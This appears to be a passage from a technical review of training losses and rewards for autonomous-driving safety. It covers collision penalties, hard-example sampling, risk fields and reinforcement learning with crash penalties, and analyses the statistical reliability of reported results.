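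*Safety-oriented pedestrian trajectory prediction at urban intersections* (Avineri, Gil and Aperstein, 2026) multiplies the squared error by 1.2 wherever a predicted coordinate is more than a metre off. At one German junction, this reduced the number of forecasts with an average error above a metre from 247 to 161 out of 59,095. Mean displacement error also fell, from 0.210 to 0.190 metres. These open-loop results do not establish that dangerous errors became less common, because the weight is the same for a pedestrian walking away from the road as for one stepping in front of a car.

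### An asymmetric loss for aircraft collision avoidance

The loss used to compress an aircraft collision avoidance system does account for the direction of an error. ACAS Xu, a system for uncrewed aircraft, uses a table to score five advisories (clear of conflict, and weak or strong turns to the left or right) and issues the one with the highest score in each situation. The table holds 600 million numbers and takes up over 2 gigabytes, too much for certified avionics. Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018), in *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, trained a 2.4-megabyte network to reproduce it.

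Trained with ordinary squared error, the network produced accurate scores, but small errors often changed which advisory scored highest. For example, if the table scores a left turn at −1.0 and clear of conflict at −1.2, a network that outputs −1.15 and −1.05 wrongly issues clear of conflict, while one that outputs −0.85 and −1.35 correctly issues the left turn. Both networks have the same squared error because every score is off by 0.15.

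Julian and colleagues therefore increased the penalty for scoring the best advisory too low or any other advisory too high. The multiplier for the best advisory is four times that for the others, because there are four others. With illustrative multipliers of 8 and 2, the first network's loss is 8 × 0.0225 + 2 × 0.0225 = 0.225. The second network's errors are in the harmless direction, so its loss stays at 0.045.

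The network trained with the asymmetric loss reproduced the table's turn advisories 90–94% of the time, against 72–74% with ordinary squared error. This compares the two losses directly, but it measures agreement with the table rather than safety. The asymmetric loss also treats all changed advisories alike, whether a strong turn becomes a weak one or disappears.

The researchers also ran 1.5 million simulated closed-loop encounters, in which the probability of a near mid-air collision fell from 1.55 in 10,000 with the table to 1.27 in 10,000 with the network. This comparison does not isolate the effect of the loss, because it did not include a network trained with ordinary squared error. Julian and colleagues attribute the improvement to the network's smooth interpolation between situations, whereas the table uses the nearest entry.

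As a side effect, the asymmetric loss widened the gap between the best score and the rest, so the adjustments that engineers apply to the scores during operation no longer changed the advisory when they should have. In later tests with an updated table and an array of smaller networks, the networks reversed their turn advice in 4.35% of encounters, compared with 2.70% for the table. When the researchers included the adjustments in deciding which advisory counted as best during training, reversals fell to 3.14%. Near mid-air collisions also fell, from 1.56 to 1.45 in 10,000, slightly below the table's 1.47.

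### Choosing difficult examples

Developers can also give an example more weight by showing it to the network more often. On average, sampling an example ten times as often has the same effect on training as multiplying its loss by ten. Bronstein, Srinivasan and colleagues (2022) did this at Waymo in *Embedding Synthetic Off-Policy Experience for Autonomous Driving via Zero-Shot Curricula*. They first trained a difficulty predictor on simulations in which several planners under development replayed recorded drives. The predictor estimates from a ten-second recording whether such a planner would cause a collision or near miss. Waymo researchers later reused the predictor in a study that combined imitation with a reward.

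The team then scored more than five million recordings, divided them into ten equal groups by difficulty, and trained new imitation policies on different selections of the recordings. Each policy drove in closed loop through 20,000 ordinary test recordings while other traffic replayed its recorded movements. The figures are averages over ten training runs. A policy fails if it collides, leaves the road or leaves the route.

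| Training data | Collisions (%) | All failures (%) | Progress relative to expert (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 1.46 | 3.33 | 81.2 |
| Random 10% | 1.50 | 3.28 | 81.1 |
| Easiest 10% | 4.15 | 5.91 | 81.9 |
| Hardest 10% | 1.23 | 3.10 | 78.0 |
| 10%, mostly hard | 1.17 | 3.07 | 80.7 |
| 10%, shifting from even to harder | 1.25 | 2.92 | 80.5 |
| Hardest 1% | 1.39 | 3.66 | 79.4 |

Training on a random tenth of the data worked as well as training on all of it, while harder selections of the same size cut collisions by about a fifth. The "mostly hard" policy was trained with 57% of its examples from the hardest group and about 2% from the easiest. On easy drives, policies trained this heavily on hard cases did no better than the random-sample policy and sometimes did worse, and they were especially prone to leave the road or the route. The policy trained on the gradual schedule had more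 easy examples and the lowest overall failure rate in the table.

Reweighting can only use situations already in the recordings. Newer methods also generate dangerous scenes and train on them. In *Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving*, Seyam, Wiederer and colleagues (2026) built scenes to make a particular planner fail, then continued its training on them. On NeuroNCAP, a closed-loop test of near-crash situations, collisions fell from 28.0% to 12.2% for the SparseDrive planner and from 37.5% to 19.2% for DiffusionDrive.

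Bronstein and colleagues' predictor worked for a planner that was not used in its training, but the scenes Seyam and colleagues generated transferred poorly between planners. Training on scenes built against SparseDrive cut DiffusionDrive's collision rate by only 6.7 percentage points, compared with 18.3 points for scenes built against DiffusionDrive itself. One plausible reason is that Bronstein and colleagues looked for situations that were hard for several planners, while Seyam and colleagues targeted the weaknesses of one.

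*CriticalScenes* (2026) turns ordinary recordings into dangerous ones and adds a demonstration of how to avoid the crash. It reports that training on these scenes reduced SparseDrive's collision rate on NeuroNCAP from 52.7% to 28.2%. The same training greatly improved UniAD's open-loop results but only modestly improved its closed-loop driving. The two studies' final rates for SparseDrive are not comparable, because it started at 52.7% in this study and 28.0% in the other.

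### Base rates and importance weights

Over-sampling dangerous cases can make a policy overestimate how common they are. Suppose a pedestrian waiting at the kerb steps out 1 time in 100. If training includes the stepping-out cases 20 times as often, they make up 20 of every 119 kerb scenes, or 17%. A policy that learns this rate may brake for many pedestrians who would have waited.

This happens when the selection depends on what happened next. If developers over-sample every scene with a pedestrian at the kerb, regardless of what happened next, the rate within those scenes stays at 1%. Bronstein's predictor uses everyone's movements over the full ten seconds, so it selects partly by outcome.

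Their results offer some evidence of over-caution. The policy trained on the hardest tenth made less progress than the one trained on a random tenth. In a separate test on busier scenes where some of the other vehicles could react, the "mostly hard" policy had fewer collisions than the random-sample policy (1.16% versus 1.47%) but made much less progress (75.5% versus 84.6%). Bronstein and colleagues do not determine the cause.

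Importance weights correct for over-sampling. If an example has probability p in the original data and probability q in the training sample, multiplying its loss by p/q restores the original average. In the kerb example, each stepping-out case gets one-twentieth the weight of an ordinary case. This brings the learned rate back to 1%, but it also removes the extra emphasis on dangerous cases.

Bronstein and colleagues tested this trade-off by raising the correction to a power β, where 0 means no correction and 1 means full correction. They used an adaptive scheme that favoured the groups with the highest current loss. In its stronger setting, the collision rate was 1.06% without correction, 1.47% with β = 0.5 and 1.99% with full correction. The fully corrected policy was clearly worse than the random-sample policy, which had a collision rate of 1.50%, even though full correction restores the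 original objective.

High variance may be part of the reason. A few large weights can dominate an average, and a standard measure of how much information is left is the effective sample size:

n_eff = (Σw)² / Σw²

In the stronger setting, at least 75% of examples came from the hardest group. If exactly 75% did and the rest came equally from the other nine groups, fully correcting for the uneven sampling would give each hard example a weight of 0.13 and every other example a weight of 3.6. A batch of 100 would then carry about as much information as 31 equally weighted examples.

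Safety weights have the same problem. A weight of 400 on one frame in 100,000 reduces the effective sample size to about 38,800. Half of the loss then depends on one recording, and if its label is wrong, the error strongly influences training.

### When the risk estimate is wrong

Too high a weight wastes some of the network's capacity on a harmless case, but too low a weight is more dangerous because training then does less to correct an important mistake. Lyssenko and colleagues found that their time-to-collision estimate can miss danger when the car moves slowly. The area the car can soon reach is then small, so a pedestrian right beside the car can appear to be in no danger, even though the car may be about to accelerate.

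They added distance to the weight for this reason. If d_max is 40 metres, a pedestrian is 10 metres away, and the slow car's time to collision is so long that κ_c is 0, distance alone still gives κ = 0.31. In their tests, both detectors found as many critical pedestrians with a weight based only on distance as with the combined weight, but they produced more false detections with distance alone.

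The form of the weight can magnify a poor estimate. *STRAP* (2025), which forecasts the paths of surrounding vehicles, multiplies the loss by

max[exp(R) − β, 1]

where R is the sum of two risk scores and β is a constant. If β is 1, a true risk of 3 gives a weight of 19, but an estimate of 2 gives only 6.4. The minimum of 1 limits the damage, because even a vehicle that the estimate wrongly treats as harmless keeps its ordinary weight.

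In *Mining the Long Tail*, Guillen-Perez (2025) compared hand-made danger scores with other ways of choosing training examples. The policies learned through offline reinforcement learning, which uses rewards but trains only on recorded data. Each policy drove 1,000 held-out scenarios in closed loop. With uniform sampling, 16.0% of scenarios ended in a collision without an imitation term and 14.0% with one.

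| What made an example more likely to be sampled | Collisions, scoring single moments (%) | Collisions, scoring whole scenarios (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-made danger score | 8.0 | 11.5 |
| Disagreement among five imitation policies | 5.5 | 8.5 |
| Rarity of the driver's action | 6.5 | 9.0 |

The danger score combined sudden movements, converging paths, closeness to the road edge, distance from the lane centre and the number of road users nearby. A crowded road or a planned lane change could therefore raise the score without being dangerous. Sampling by this rough score still reduced collisions substantially, but sampling by disagreement between policies worked better. The difference between their collision rates, 8.0% and 5.5%, is only 25 collisions, so the ranking of the two methods is less certain than the overall benefit of selective sampling.

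Risk estimates can also guide a vehicle after training. In *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, Miao, Darir and Mitra leave the perception network unchanged and correct its output while the car drives. A second network estimates the range of true situations that could have produced each reading, and the controller acts on the riskiest situation in that range. If the camera system reports a gap of 20 metres but the range runs from 14 to 24, the car behaves as if the gap were 14.

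The correction was tested in CARLA on 45 combinations of road, weather and controller in which the uncorrected car had crashed or left its lane. It prevented the failure in 33 of them, and those drives took on average 2.8% longer than with perfect perception. In the other 12, the true situation fell outside the estimated range, so the controller was not preparing for the worst case. On held-out data the range contained the true situation 91.2% of the time, but a drive involves many readings, and a few misses at the wrong moment can cause a crash.

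## Adding collision penalties to imitation losses

A weight changes how much an error counts, but the error still measures distance from the recording. A collision penalty is a separate term that depends on where the plan puts the car relative to other road users. Designers usually add another for leaving the road:

L = L_imitation + λ_col · L_col + λ_road · L_road

Each λ is a constant that sets how much its penalty counts against resemblance to the human driver.

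### Penalising a near miss

The simplest penalty is 1 if the plan hits something and 0 if it does not. Training has trouble using it, because training makes small changes that lower the loss, and moving a colliding path by a centimetre usually leaves the penalty at 1. Many designs therefore use a hinge, which starts at a safety distance d_safe and grows as the gap d shrinks:

L_col = max(0, d_safe − d)

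Within the safety distance, the penalty falls as the plan moves farther from an obstacle, so training pushes it away before contact occurs.

In the earlier example, the recorded driver passed the cyclist with a gap of 0.4 metres, and two plans that were each half a metre off the recording had the same squared error, 0.25. With d_safe set to 1 metre and λ to 0.5, the plan that leaves a gap of 0.9 metres now has a loss of 0.25 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.30. The plan that hits the cyclist overlaps by 0.1 metres, which counts as a gap of −0.1, so its loss is 0.25 + 0.5 × 1.1 = 0.80.

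The recorded path also incurs a penalty, because the human passed closer than 1 metre. For a plan with a gap of x metres, up to 1 metre, the loss is

(x − 0.4)² + λ(1 − x)

which is lowest at x = 0.4 + λ/2. With λ at 0.5, the policy learns to leave 0.65 metres. With λ at 0.05 it leaves 0.425 metres, barely more than the human did, and it keeps the full metre only if λ is at least 1.2.

### ChauffeurNet and the missing near-crashes

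*ChauffeurNet* (2018) describes an early Waymo planner trained with such penalties. For each future moment, the network predicts a heatmap B, which gives the likelihood that the car will cover each pixel of a top-down map W pixels wide and H pixels high. The collision loss multiplies it by a mask, Obj, that is 1 wherever another road user will be:

L_col = (1/WH) Σ B(x, y) · Obj(x, y)

The road loss has the same form, but its mask covers everything that is not road. Both losses provide a gradient even though the masks are binary, because moving some likelihood off a masked pixel lowers the loss.

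The training set contained about 60 days of driving and no collisions. Once the policy had learned to stay near the recorded paths, its predicted position would rarely overlap anything, so the penalty would have almost no effect. The researchers therefore made altered copies of the recordings. They shifted the car by up to half a metre in each direction at the middle of its path, turned it by up to 60 degrees, and fitted a smooth path back to the original route. They kept copies in which the car hit something or left the road, and gave each copy a tenth of the weight of a real example.

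When a copy ends in a collision, however, the imitation loss trains the policy to follow the colliding path while the penalty trains it to avoid that path. The researchers tried two remedies. One was to halve the weight on imitation, and the other was "imitation dropout", which switches off the imitation losses for a random half of the examples.

Each variant drove 20 closed-loop runs past a parked car, at four locations and five starting speeds. Plain imitation led to a collision in about half the runs, and so did the variant with altered copies and full-strength penalties. Halving the imitation weight did not help either. Dropout cut the collision rate to 10%, or two runs. The penalty therefore worked here only when some examples had no imitation loss to oppose it. However, in two of 20 runs behind a slow car, the policy trained with dropout tried to pass too aggressively and grazed the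 road edge. Halving the imitation weight worked better in that test.

### Collision terms in UniAD and VAD

UniAD and VAD, the camera-based planners from 2023, also have collision terms in their training losses. *Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Xiong, Liu and colleagues, 2025) explains that UniAD's term adds up the overlap between the car's box and the boxes of other road users, with a safety distance around the car. VAD checks the plan against the single most likely path it predicts for each road user. *PPAD* (2023) extends this to every predicted path and multiplies each penalty by the path's predicted probability. If a cyclist has a 20% chance of swerving in front of the car and the penalty for that path is 0.5, PPAD adds 0.1, while VAD adds nothing.

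Xiong and colleagues point out that UniAD's loss ignores speed, so its size does not reflect how severe a crash would be. The loss can also miss fast collisions entirely. UniAD plans points half a second apart, and a car travelling at 15 m/s covers 7.5 metres between them. The car's box is 4.1 metres long and a pedestrian takes up about half a metre, so the two overlap for only 4.6 metres of travel, or 6.6 metres with a one-metre margin at each end. A plan can therefore pass straight through a standing pedestrian between two of these points without any penalty, while a plan that hits the pedestrian at 2 m/s is penalised at several points.

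UniAD was trained with a collision term, but it still collided in 63.9% of runs on NeuroNCAP's near-crash scenarios, even with the optional last step that bends its path away from road users. Xiong and colleagues trained a small monitor to predict from UniAD's internal signals and forecasts whether the collision loss would be positive. Braking whenever the monitor raised an alarm cut the collision rate to 23.7%, so UniAD's signals and forecasts already contained information about many of the crashes it failed to avoid.

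That test did not penalize unnecessary braking, because every scenario was dangerous. On ordinary nuScenes recordings, a monitor set to detect 71–84% of collision episodes, depending on the planner, raised a false alarm every 30 seconds.

*Old-School Planners Drive (Sometimes) Better Than Learned Ones* (2026) also traces some of UniAD's crashes to its planning. UniAD hit a car in 182 simulated runs, and in 31 of them a conventional planner completed the route using UniAD's perception. UniAD's path-bending step also ignores the road edge, which helps explain the extra crossings that Li and colleagues found. *LaWanle* (2026) found that when this step moved a point by more than a metre, it took the plan off the drivable area in 4.6% of cases and brought it back onto the drivable area in only 0.6%.

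### Ranking candidate paths by cost

Some planners learn a cost for each place the car could go and then choose a path with a low total. Neural Motion Planner (NMP) and ST-P3, from 2019 and 2022, did this for every cell of a map grid, including cells the car could not reach. In *Beyond Waypoint Regression*, Abouelazm, Polley and colleagues (2026) instead score 512 paths that the car could physically drive. They train the costs with a ranking loss:

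loss for candidate i = max(0, C* − Cᵢ + mᵢ)

C* is the cost the network assigns to the recorded path, Cᵢ is the cost it assigns to candidate path i, and mᵢ is the margin by which Cᵢ should exceed C*. Older ranking losses set the margin mainly by the candidate's distance from the recorded path. The new loss also raises the margin sharply if the candidate hits something or leaves the road.

Suppose the model assigns a cost of 20 to the recorded path and 35 to a candidate half a metre away that hits a cyclist. With a distance margin of 5, the loss is max(0, 20 − 35 + 5) = 0, so training doesn't change either cost. If the collision raises the margin to 40, the loss is 25, and training raises the candidate's cost relative to that of the recorded path.

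The researchers trained the same planner with five versions of the loss. They tested each trained version on nuScenes and on recordings from German roads that were not in its training data.

| Ranking loss | nuScenes: displacement error (m) | nuScenes: collisions (%) | Germany: displacement error (m) | Germany: collisions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NMP style | 0.76 | 0.33 | 2.29 | 0.84 |
| ST-P3 style | 0.61 | 0.12 | 3.26 | 0.83 |
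| New margin, distance only | 0.72 | 0.20 | 2.36 | 1.71 |
| New margin, collisions and road only | 0.88 | 0.11 | 2.34 | 1.48 |
| New margin, all three | 0.71 | 0.07 | 2.31 | 0.68 |

The ST-P3-style loss had the lowest displacement error on nuScenes, but the full safety margin had a lower collision rate, 0.07% against 0.12%. Removing distance from the margin made collisions more common in both tests, even though it widened the gap between the costs of safe and unsafe candidates on nuScenes.

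The collision rate also depended on the forecasts used for the collision margin. When Abouelazm and colleagues checked candidates against only the most likely future, the collision rate on nuScenes was 0.12%. Checking them against several possible futures lowered the rate to 0.07% but increased the displacement error by 7 centimetres.

### How many collisions lie behind the percentages

The nuScenes test has 6,019 frames from about 50 minutes of driving. A collision rate of 0.12% is about seven frames and 0.07% is about four, a difference of three frames. If two equally safe planners had 11 collisions between them in different frames, chance would produce a split of seven to four or wider more than half the time. Even if the new loss prevented collisions in three frames and caused no new ones, the result could easily be luck.

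These rates are averages over plans of one, two and three seconds. For the full margin, the three rates are 0%, 0.02% and 0.18%, or about 0, 1 and 11 frames. The frames are not independent, because they are half a second apart and each plan covers up to three seconds, so one dangerous moment can count several times. Reliably detecting a difference between 0.12% and 0.07% would take roughly 60,000 independent frames per planner, ten times as many as the test contains.

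Retraining the same planner can change its collision rate by more than the improvement attributed to a new loss. Xiong and colleagues retrained the later parts of UniAD five times with different random starting values, and its collision rate ranged from 0.21% to 0.30%. *FocalAD* (2025) reports that a loss focused on the road users most relevant to the plan reduced the collision rate from 0.12% to 0.09%, a difference of about two frames.

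Collision rates from different papers may not measure the same events. According to *ActiveAD* (2024), UniAD's evaluation counts overlaps with vehicles only, at exactly one, two and three seconds. VAD's also counts pedestrians and averages over all time steps up to each of those times.

The German recordings last 2.58 hours, or about 18,600 frames at nuScenes' rate of two per second. On that estimate, the ST-P3 style of loss produced about 154 colliding frames and the full margin about 126, a difference that could still be due to chance. The distance-only margin, which leaves out the safety terms, produced about 318. The gap between it and the full margin is much harder to attribute to chance, so this comparison is the best evidence for the safety terms.

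### Training on simulated safety scores

A planner can also learn to predict the results of safety checks. Hydra-MDP (2024) starts with a fixed list of candidate paths. Before training, a simulator runs each path through the recorded scene and checks it for failures such as collisions and leaving the road. The network learns to predict these results from sensor data, and the planner chooses the path with the best combination of predicted results. Researchers call this distillation because the network learns to reproduce the output of a slower program that uses the true positions of everything in the scene.

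If s is 1 for a candidate that stays clear and 0 for one that collides, and ŝ is the predicted probability that it stays clear, the usual loss is

−[s log ŝ + (1 − s) log(1 − ŝ)]

For a colliding path, a prediction of 0.9 gives a loss of 2.30 and a prediction of 0.1 gives 0.11. The simulator's checks can be simple yes-or-no rules because training adjusts the prediction rather than the path. Many of the candidate paths are also ones no human would drive, so they include crashes, which had to be created for ChauffeurNet by altering recordings.

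*SafeDrive* uses a more detailed training signal. Besides learning scores for the whole scene, its network learns the probability of avoiding each road user at each half-second, then multiplies these probabilities together. With 20 road users and eight time steps, 160 probabilities of 0.99 multiply to only 0.20. Danger at one moment is closely related to danger at the next, so the product is a poor estimate of the true probability, but it can still rank candidates.

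On NAVSIM's 12,146 test scenes, the collision score was 99.2 with whole-scene predictions alone, 99.3 when the planner also discarded paths that overlapped its forecasts, and 99.5 with the detailed predictions. The rise from 99.2 to 99.5 corresponds to a drop from roughly 97 collisions to 61, which would rarely happen by chance. Part of the gain may come from using the predictions to choose a path, not from their effect on training. SafeDrive also learned the same checks that the benchmark scores, and it did not keep its lead in closed-loop driving. One of its failures was a collision with a pedestrian stepping out of a stopped car whose door had begun to open.

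*DriveSafer* (Sural and Rajkumar, 2026) added penalties to the loss of DiffusionDrive, a planner that generates paths by refining random noise. The collision term is a hinge on the distance to each road user, and other terms penalise leaving the road and jerky driving. The number of NAVSIM scenes with a PDM Score of zero fell from 653 to 340.

Most of the improvement came from fewer off-road cases, which fell from 448 to 154. The collision score rose only from 98.2 to 98.3, and the time-to-collision score fell from 94.7 to 94.6. After the network plans a path, DriveSafer also checks alternatives against the map and picks the safest. Sural and Rajkumar do not test the training penalties without this step, so the map check could account for much of the gain.

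The formula may help explain the small effect on collisions. It averages the penalty over all road users and time steps. In a scene with 20 road users and eight steps, coming one metre too close to one of them at one step adds only 1/160, or about 0.006, before weighting. It also measures distance between centres, so the hinge gives two cars the same penalty whether they are side by side or nose to tail. With centres 3 metres apart, two cars 4.1 metres long and 1.85 metres wide have more than a metre between them side by side but overlap by more than a metre nose to tail.

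### Learning which places are riskier

Nobody can measure the true risk of a spot on the road, so designers usually calculate it from formulas with hand-set coefficients. In *Data-Driven Risk Fields for Safer End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Tian, Liu and colleagues (2026) use such rules only to decide which of two places is riskier. Places where the car and another road user would be at the same moment rank highest. Below them come places where their paths cross at different times, and then places that another road user will occupy. For a pair of places i and j, the loss is

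max(0, γ − y(r̂ᵢ − r̂ⱼ))

where r̂ is the predicted risk, γ is the required margin, and y is 1 if i is riskier and −1 if j is. If γ is 0.5 and the network gives the riskier place 0.4 and the safer one 0.7, the loss is 0.8. It is zero for predictions of 1.2 and 0.7, and also for 12 and 7, because only the order and the margin matter. The risk map does not choose the path. Learning to predict it shapes the internal features that the planner uses.

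The researchers compared their model with TransFuser++, a strong existing planner, on Bench2Drive's 220 routes.

| Model | Driving Score | Routes with a collision (%) |
|---|---|---|
| TransFuser++, one frame | 84.41 | 20.45 |
| Risk field, one frame | 85.21 | 25.45 |
| TransFuser++, four frames | 85.65 | 22.73 |
| Risk field, four frames | 88.78 | 15.91 |

With four frames of input, the risk field cut the number of routes with a collision from 50 to 35, and driving was no slower. With one frame, the number rose from 45 to 56. A single frame shows little about how other road users are moving, which may make their future positions too hard to predict. Neither difference is large enough to rule out chance.

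Training the four-frame model to reproduce the hand-set risk scores gave a Driving Score of 85.41, slightly below TransFuser++, while training it to learn their order gave 88.78. This favours relative risk, although one model's score can vary by that much between runs. Removing the risk task cut the score to 62.40, but that comparison exaggerates the task's value because the second stage of training drops the ordinary object-detection tasks. Without the risk task, almost nothing in the loss teaches the network about other road users.

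*READ* (2026) also trains a risk field together with the planner, but uses recorded behaviour as well as geometry. It treats the human driver's path as low risk, and occupied space and off-road areas as high risk.

### Hand-picked weights and traffic that does not react

Designers often choose the λ values by judgement. *Early Goal-Guided Multi-Scale Fusion for Real-Time Vision–Language Driving* (Patapati and Srinivasan, 2025) uses 0.1 for a smoothness penalty and 0.05 for a collision penalty, values meant to improve stability and safety without overpowering imitation. The system had a collision rate of 1.2%, against 2.6% for an earlier one, but the two differ in many ways. Patapati and Srinivasan tested their system without the smoothness penalty but not without the collision penalty, so the collision penalty's contribution is unknown.

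The effect of a weight also depends on the units of its penalty. In the cyclist example, measuring the gap in centimetres would make a λ of 0.05 act like 5. The timing of the penalty matters too. Patapati and Srinivasan's collision term covers the next second, in which a car at 15 m/s travels 15 metres. Braking hard, at 6 m/s², the car needs almost 19 metres to stop, so for a stationary obstacle the penalty may appear only when braking can no longer prevent the crash.

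Penalties calculated against recorded traffic have a different problem, which is that the other drivers cannot respond to the plan. Suppose a car merges at 8 m/s, 12 metres ahead of another travelling at 12 m/s. In the recording, the car behind keeps its speed and closes the gap in three seconds, so the plan incurs a collision penalty. A real driver who braked gently at 1.5 m/s² would close only 5.3 metres before matching speeds, leaving almost 7 metres. Training on this penalty therefore discourages a merge that the driver behind could accommodate.

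Risky maneuvers can also go unpenalized. If another driver in the recording waited for the human to turn, that driver still waits when the policy hesitates, so a late turn incurs no penalty. On a real road, the other driver might have stopped waiting and pulled out. DriveSafer's training penalties and NAVSIM's simulated scores both have this limitation.

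## Reinforcement learning with crash penalties in simulation

In reinforcement learning, the policy drives in a simulator and receives a penalty for the crashes it causes there. An imitation loss, even with a collision penalty, still starts from a recording of someone else's driving.

### How a crash changes the policy

A round of training begins with a rollout. The policy drives from a starting scene and draws each action at random from its learned distribution, so it tries something slightly different each time. Each step earns a reward, with a large penalty for a crash, which usually ends the drive. A second network, the critic, estimates the value V(s) of each state, which is the discounted reward the policy can still expect from there. The gap between what happened and what the critic expected is

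δₜ = rₜ + γV(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ)

Xiaomi's *DriveZero* (2026) describes a policy that makes five decisions a second, with γ at 0.99 and a reward of −1 for a collision. Suppose the critic expects a further 0.6 of reward just before the car hits something. No reward follows a crash, so δ = −1 − 0.6 = −1.6. Earlier actions share the blame through a running sum called the advantage:

Aₜ = δₜ + 0.95 · γ · Aₜ₊₁

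If every earlier step matched the critic's prediction, the action one second before the crash has an advantage of −1.18 and the action two seconds before it has −0.87. The update then makes actions with a positive advantage more likely and actions with a negative one less likely. Most of the policies below are trained with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which limits each change. With DriveZero's settings, moving an action's probability more than 20% from its old value in one round brings no further gain in the training objective.

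A flat crash penalty of −1 is enough for this method. Training compares the outcomes of different actions, so it does not require the gradient of the penalty with respect to the path.

The same arithmetic explains how a policy can learn to recover from dangerous states, which recordings of careful drivers don't let it practise. Suppose the car has drifted towards a parked van, and the critic has learned that drives from this state usually end in a crash, so V is −0.8. Another crash gives a δ of only −0.2. A sharp swerve that brings the car back to a state worth 0.6 gives a δ of 0.99 × 0.6 + 0.8 = 1.39, and the update makes that swerve more likely.

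Simulators can also stage emergencies. DriveZero's simulator marks 3% of the vehicles just ahead of the car as possible hazards, and at every step each of these has a 5% chance of braking to a stop at up to 10 m/s². The drawback of learning from crashes is that the policy needs many of them, because each shows only that the drive went badly, not what the policy should have done instead.

### Waymo's combination of imitation and reward

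In 2022, Lu and colleagues gave the approach its first large test on recorded human driving. Their method, BC-SAC, joins behaviour cloning, which is plain imitation, to soft actor-critic, a reinforcement-learning algorithm that shifts the policy towards actions the critic values highly. They used more than 100,000 miles of driving in San Francisco, cut into ten-second segments, and a reward with two parts:

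R_collision = min(d − 1, 0)  
R_road = min(e − 1, 0), but never below −2

Here d is the distance in metres to the nearest vehicle, and e is the distance to the road edge, which is negative when the car is off the road. The penalty is 0.6 at every step when the car passes a parked car with 0.4 metres to spare, 1 when it touches the parked car, and 1.5 when it is half a metre off the road. In a smaller experiment, this graded reward led to fewer failures than a flat −1 for each collision or road departure.

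The reward has no terms for progress, lane-keeping or stopping at red lights, which the policy learns from the imitation log-likelihood. Both terms guide the policy in states that are well represented in the recordings, while the reward dominates in states the recordings lack.

The researchers compared four kinds of training on the hardest tenth of the segments, selected with Bronstein and colleagues' difficulty predictor. A failure is a collision or a road departure. The figures are averages over three training runs.

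| Training | Failures, hardest 1% of scenes (%) | Failures, all scenes (%) | Progress relative to human, all scenes (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain imitation | 5.79 | 3.64 | 98.1 |
| Closed-loop imitation (MGAIL) | 4.21 | 2.45 | 96.6 |
| Reward only (SAC) | 4.33 | 5.60 | 71.1 |
| Imitation and reward (BC-SAC) | 2.59 | 2.81 | 87.6 |

The often-quoted 38% reduction is the fall from 4.21% with MGAIL to 2.59% on the hardest scenes. MGAIL also learns by driving in the simulator, but it is trained only to imitate the human driver. Practice in simulation therefore accounts for roughly half of the whole fall from 5.79% to 2.59%, and the reward accounts for the rest.

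BC-SAC failed slightly more often than MGAIL on the full mix of scenes and covered nine percentage points less of the route. Adding a small reward for progress recovered much of that distance with little harm to safety, but a large reward made the policy less safe. The policy trained on reward alone swerved, accelerated abruptly and covered only 71% of the human's distance.

The main weakness is that the simulated traffic replayed its recorded movements and could not react to the car. Lu and colleagues sorted 40 failures of each policy by cause. In 15 of BC-SAC's failures and 6 of MGAIL's, another vehicle ran into the car because the car was not where the human driver had been. A real driver might have braked, so the failure rate probably overstates how dangerous BC-SAC is. Training also penalised collisions of this kind, which pushed the policy to keep to the human's timing.

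Another seven of BC-SAC's failures, and none of MGAIL's, came from entering the wrong lane or merging badly, which the reward does not directly cover. BC-SAC also discounted future collisions heavily, with a discount factor of 0.92. If the policy acted at the recordings' rate of 15 steps a second, a collision two seconds away counted for only 8% of its full penalty.

### Route progress as the only reward

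A policy that learns without human examples needs a reward that covers the whole task. Roach, a 2021 CARLA policy that later researchers often built on, was trained with a reward that adds up separate terms at every step for keeping a desired speed, holding the right position and pointing the right way. Hand-written rules set the desired speed and lower it to zero at a red light.

Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues (2025) found in *CaRL* that this reward sometimes taught the policy to wait at green lights. CARLA's lights are often red for a long time and green only briefly. Suppose a light is red for 30 seconds and green for 5, and the speed term gives one point per second for matching the desired speed. A car that waits through the green loses at most 5 points, then gains 30 for standing still during the next red. A car that drives on has to match a changing speed in traffic to gain as much,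 and it may crash. In many training runs the policy eventually stopped waiting at green lights, but the finished policies still slowed down as they approached them, presumably to catch the next red.

Jaeger and colleagues replaced the sum with a single source of reward:

rₜ = RCₜ × (p₁ × p₂ × …) − T

RCₜ is the percentage of the route that the car covers in the step. Each soft penalty p is 1 if the car follows a rule, such as the speed limit, and less than 1 if it does not. T is 1 for a collision or a red-light violation and 0 otherwise. A collision also ends the episode.

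If a step covers 0.1% of the route while a soft penalty of 0.5 applies, the policy earns 0.05 points. If it drives the first 60% cleanly and then crashes, it ends with 60 − 1 = 59 points before discounting, instead of 100. Of the 41 points lost, 40 are for the part of the route it didn't drive, so a crash near the end loses far fewer points than one near the start. Waiting at a green light earns nothing, and no behaviour can earn more than 100 points.

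The new reward gives the policy less guidance during training, and the policy performed worse at first. The result changed with the batch size, the number of driving steps that training averages for each update. The table gives Driving Scores on 36 CARLA routes, with the standard deviation across five training runs.

| Reward | Batch of 256 | Batch of 1,024 |
|---|---|---|
| Roach | 34 ± 7 | 2 ± 2 |
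| CaRL | 21 ± 11 | 38 ± 3 |

With large batches and the Roach reward, the policy stood still on many routes. A stationary car in the middle of its lane receives the full reward for position and heading and loses reward only for speed. By the end of training, the policy had begun to accelerate but had not learned to steer. Jaeger and colleagues suggest that random variation in small batches helps training escape such local optima, and that larger batches reduce this variation.

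The difference between 38 and 34, with each reward at its better batch size, is small. The CaRL reward's advantage is that it makes large-scale training possible, because many simulators can fill a large batch in parallel. Going from 10 million driving steps to 300 million, with batches of 16,384, raised the Driving Score from 31 to 64. Route completion rose from 63% to 82%, so most of the gain came from fewer infractions. Dividing the average Driving Score by average route completion suggests that infractions removed about half of the attainable score before and about a fifth afterwards.

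The final policy leads Roach by 42 points, but that margin does not come from the reward alone. Better PPO settings had already raised Roach from 22 to 34, and CaRL trained on 30 times as much driving. PDM-Lite, a rule-based planner, still scored higher, at 73, although it has advance information about which test scenario is coming. All of these planners also receive the true positions of other road users, which a real car would have to estimate from its sensors.

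### Traffic made of copies of the policy

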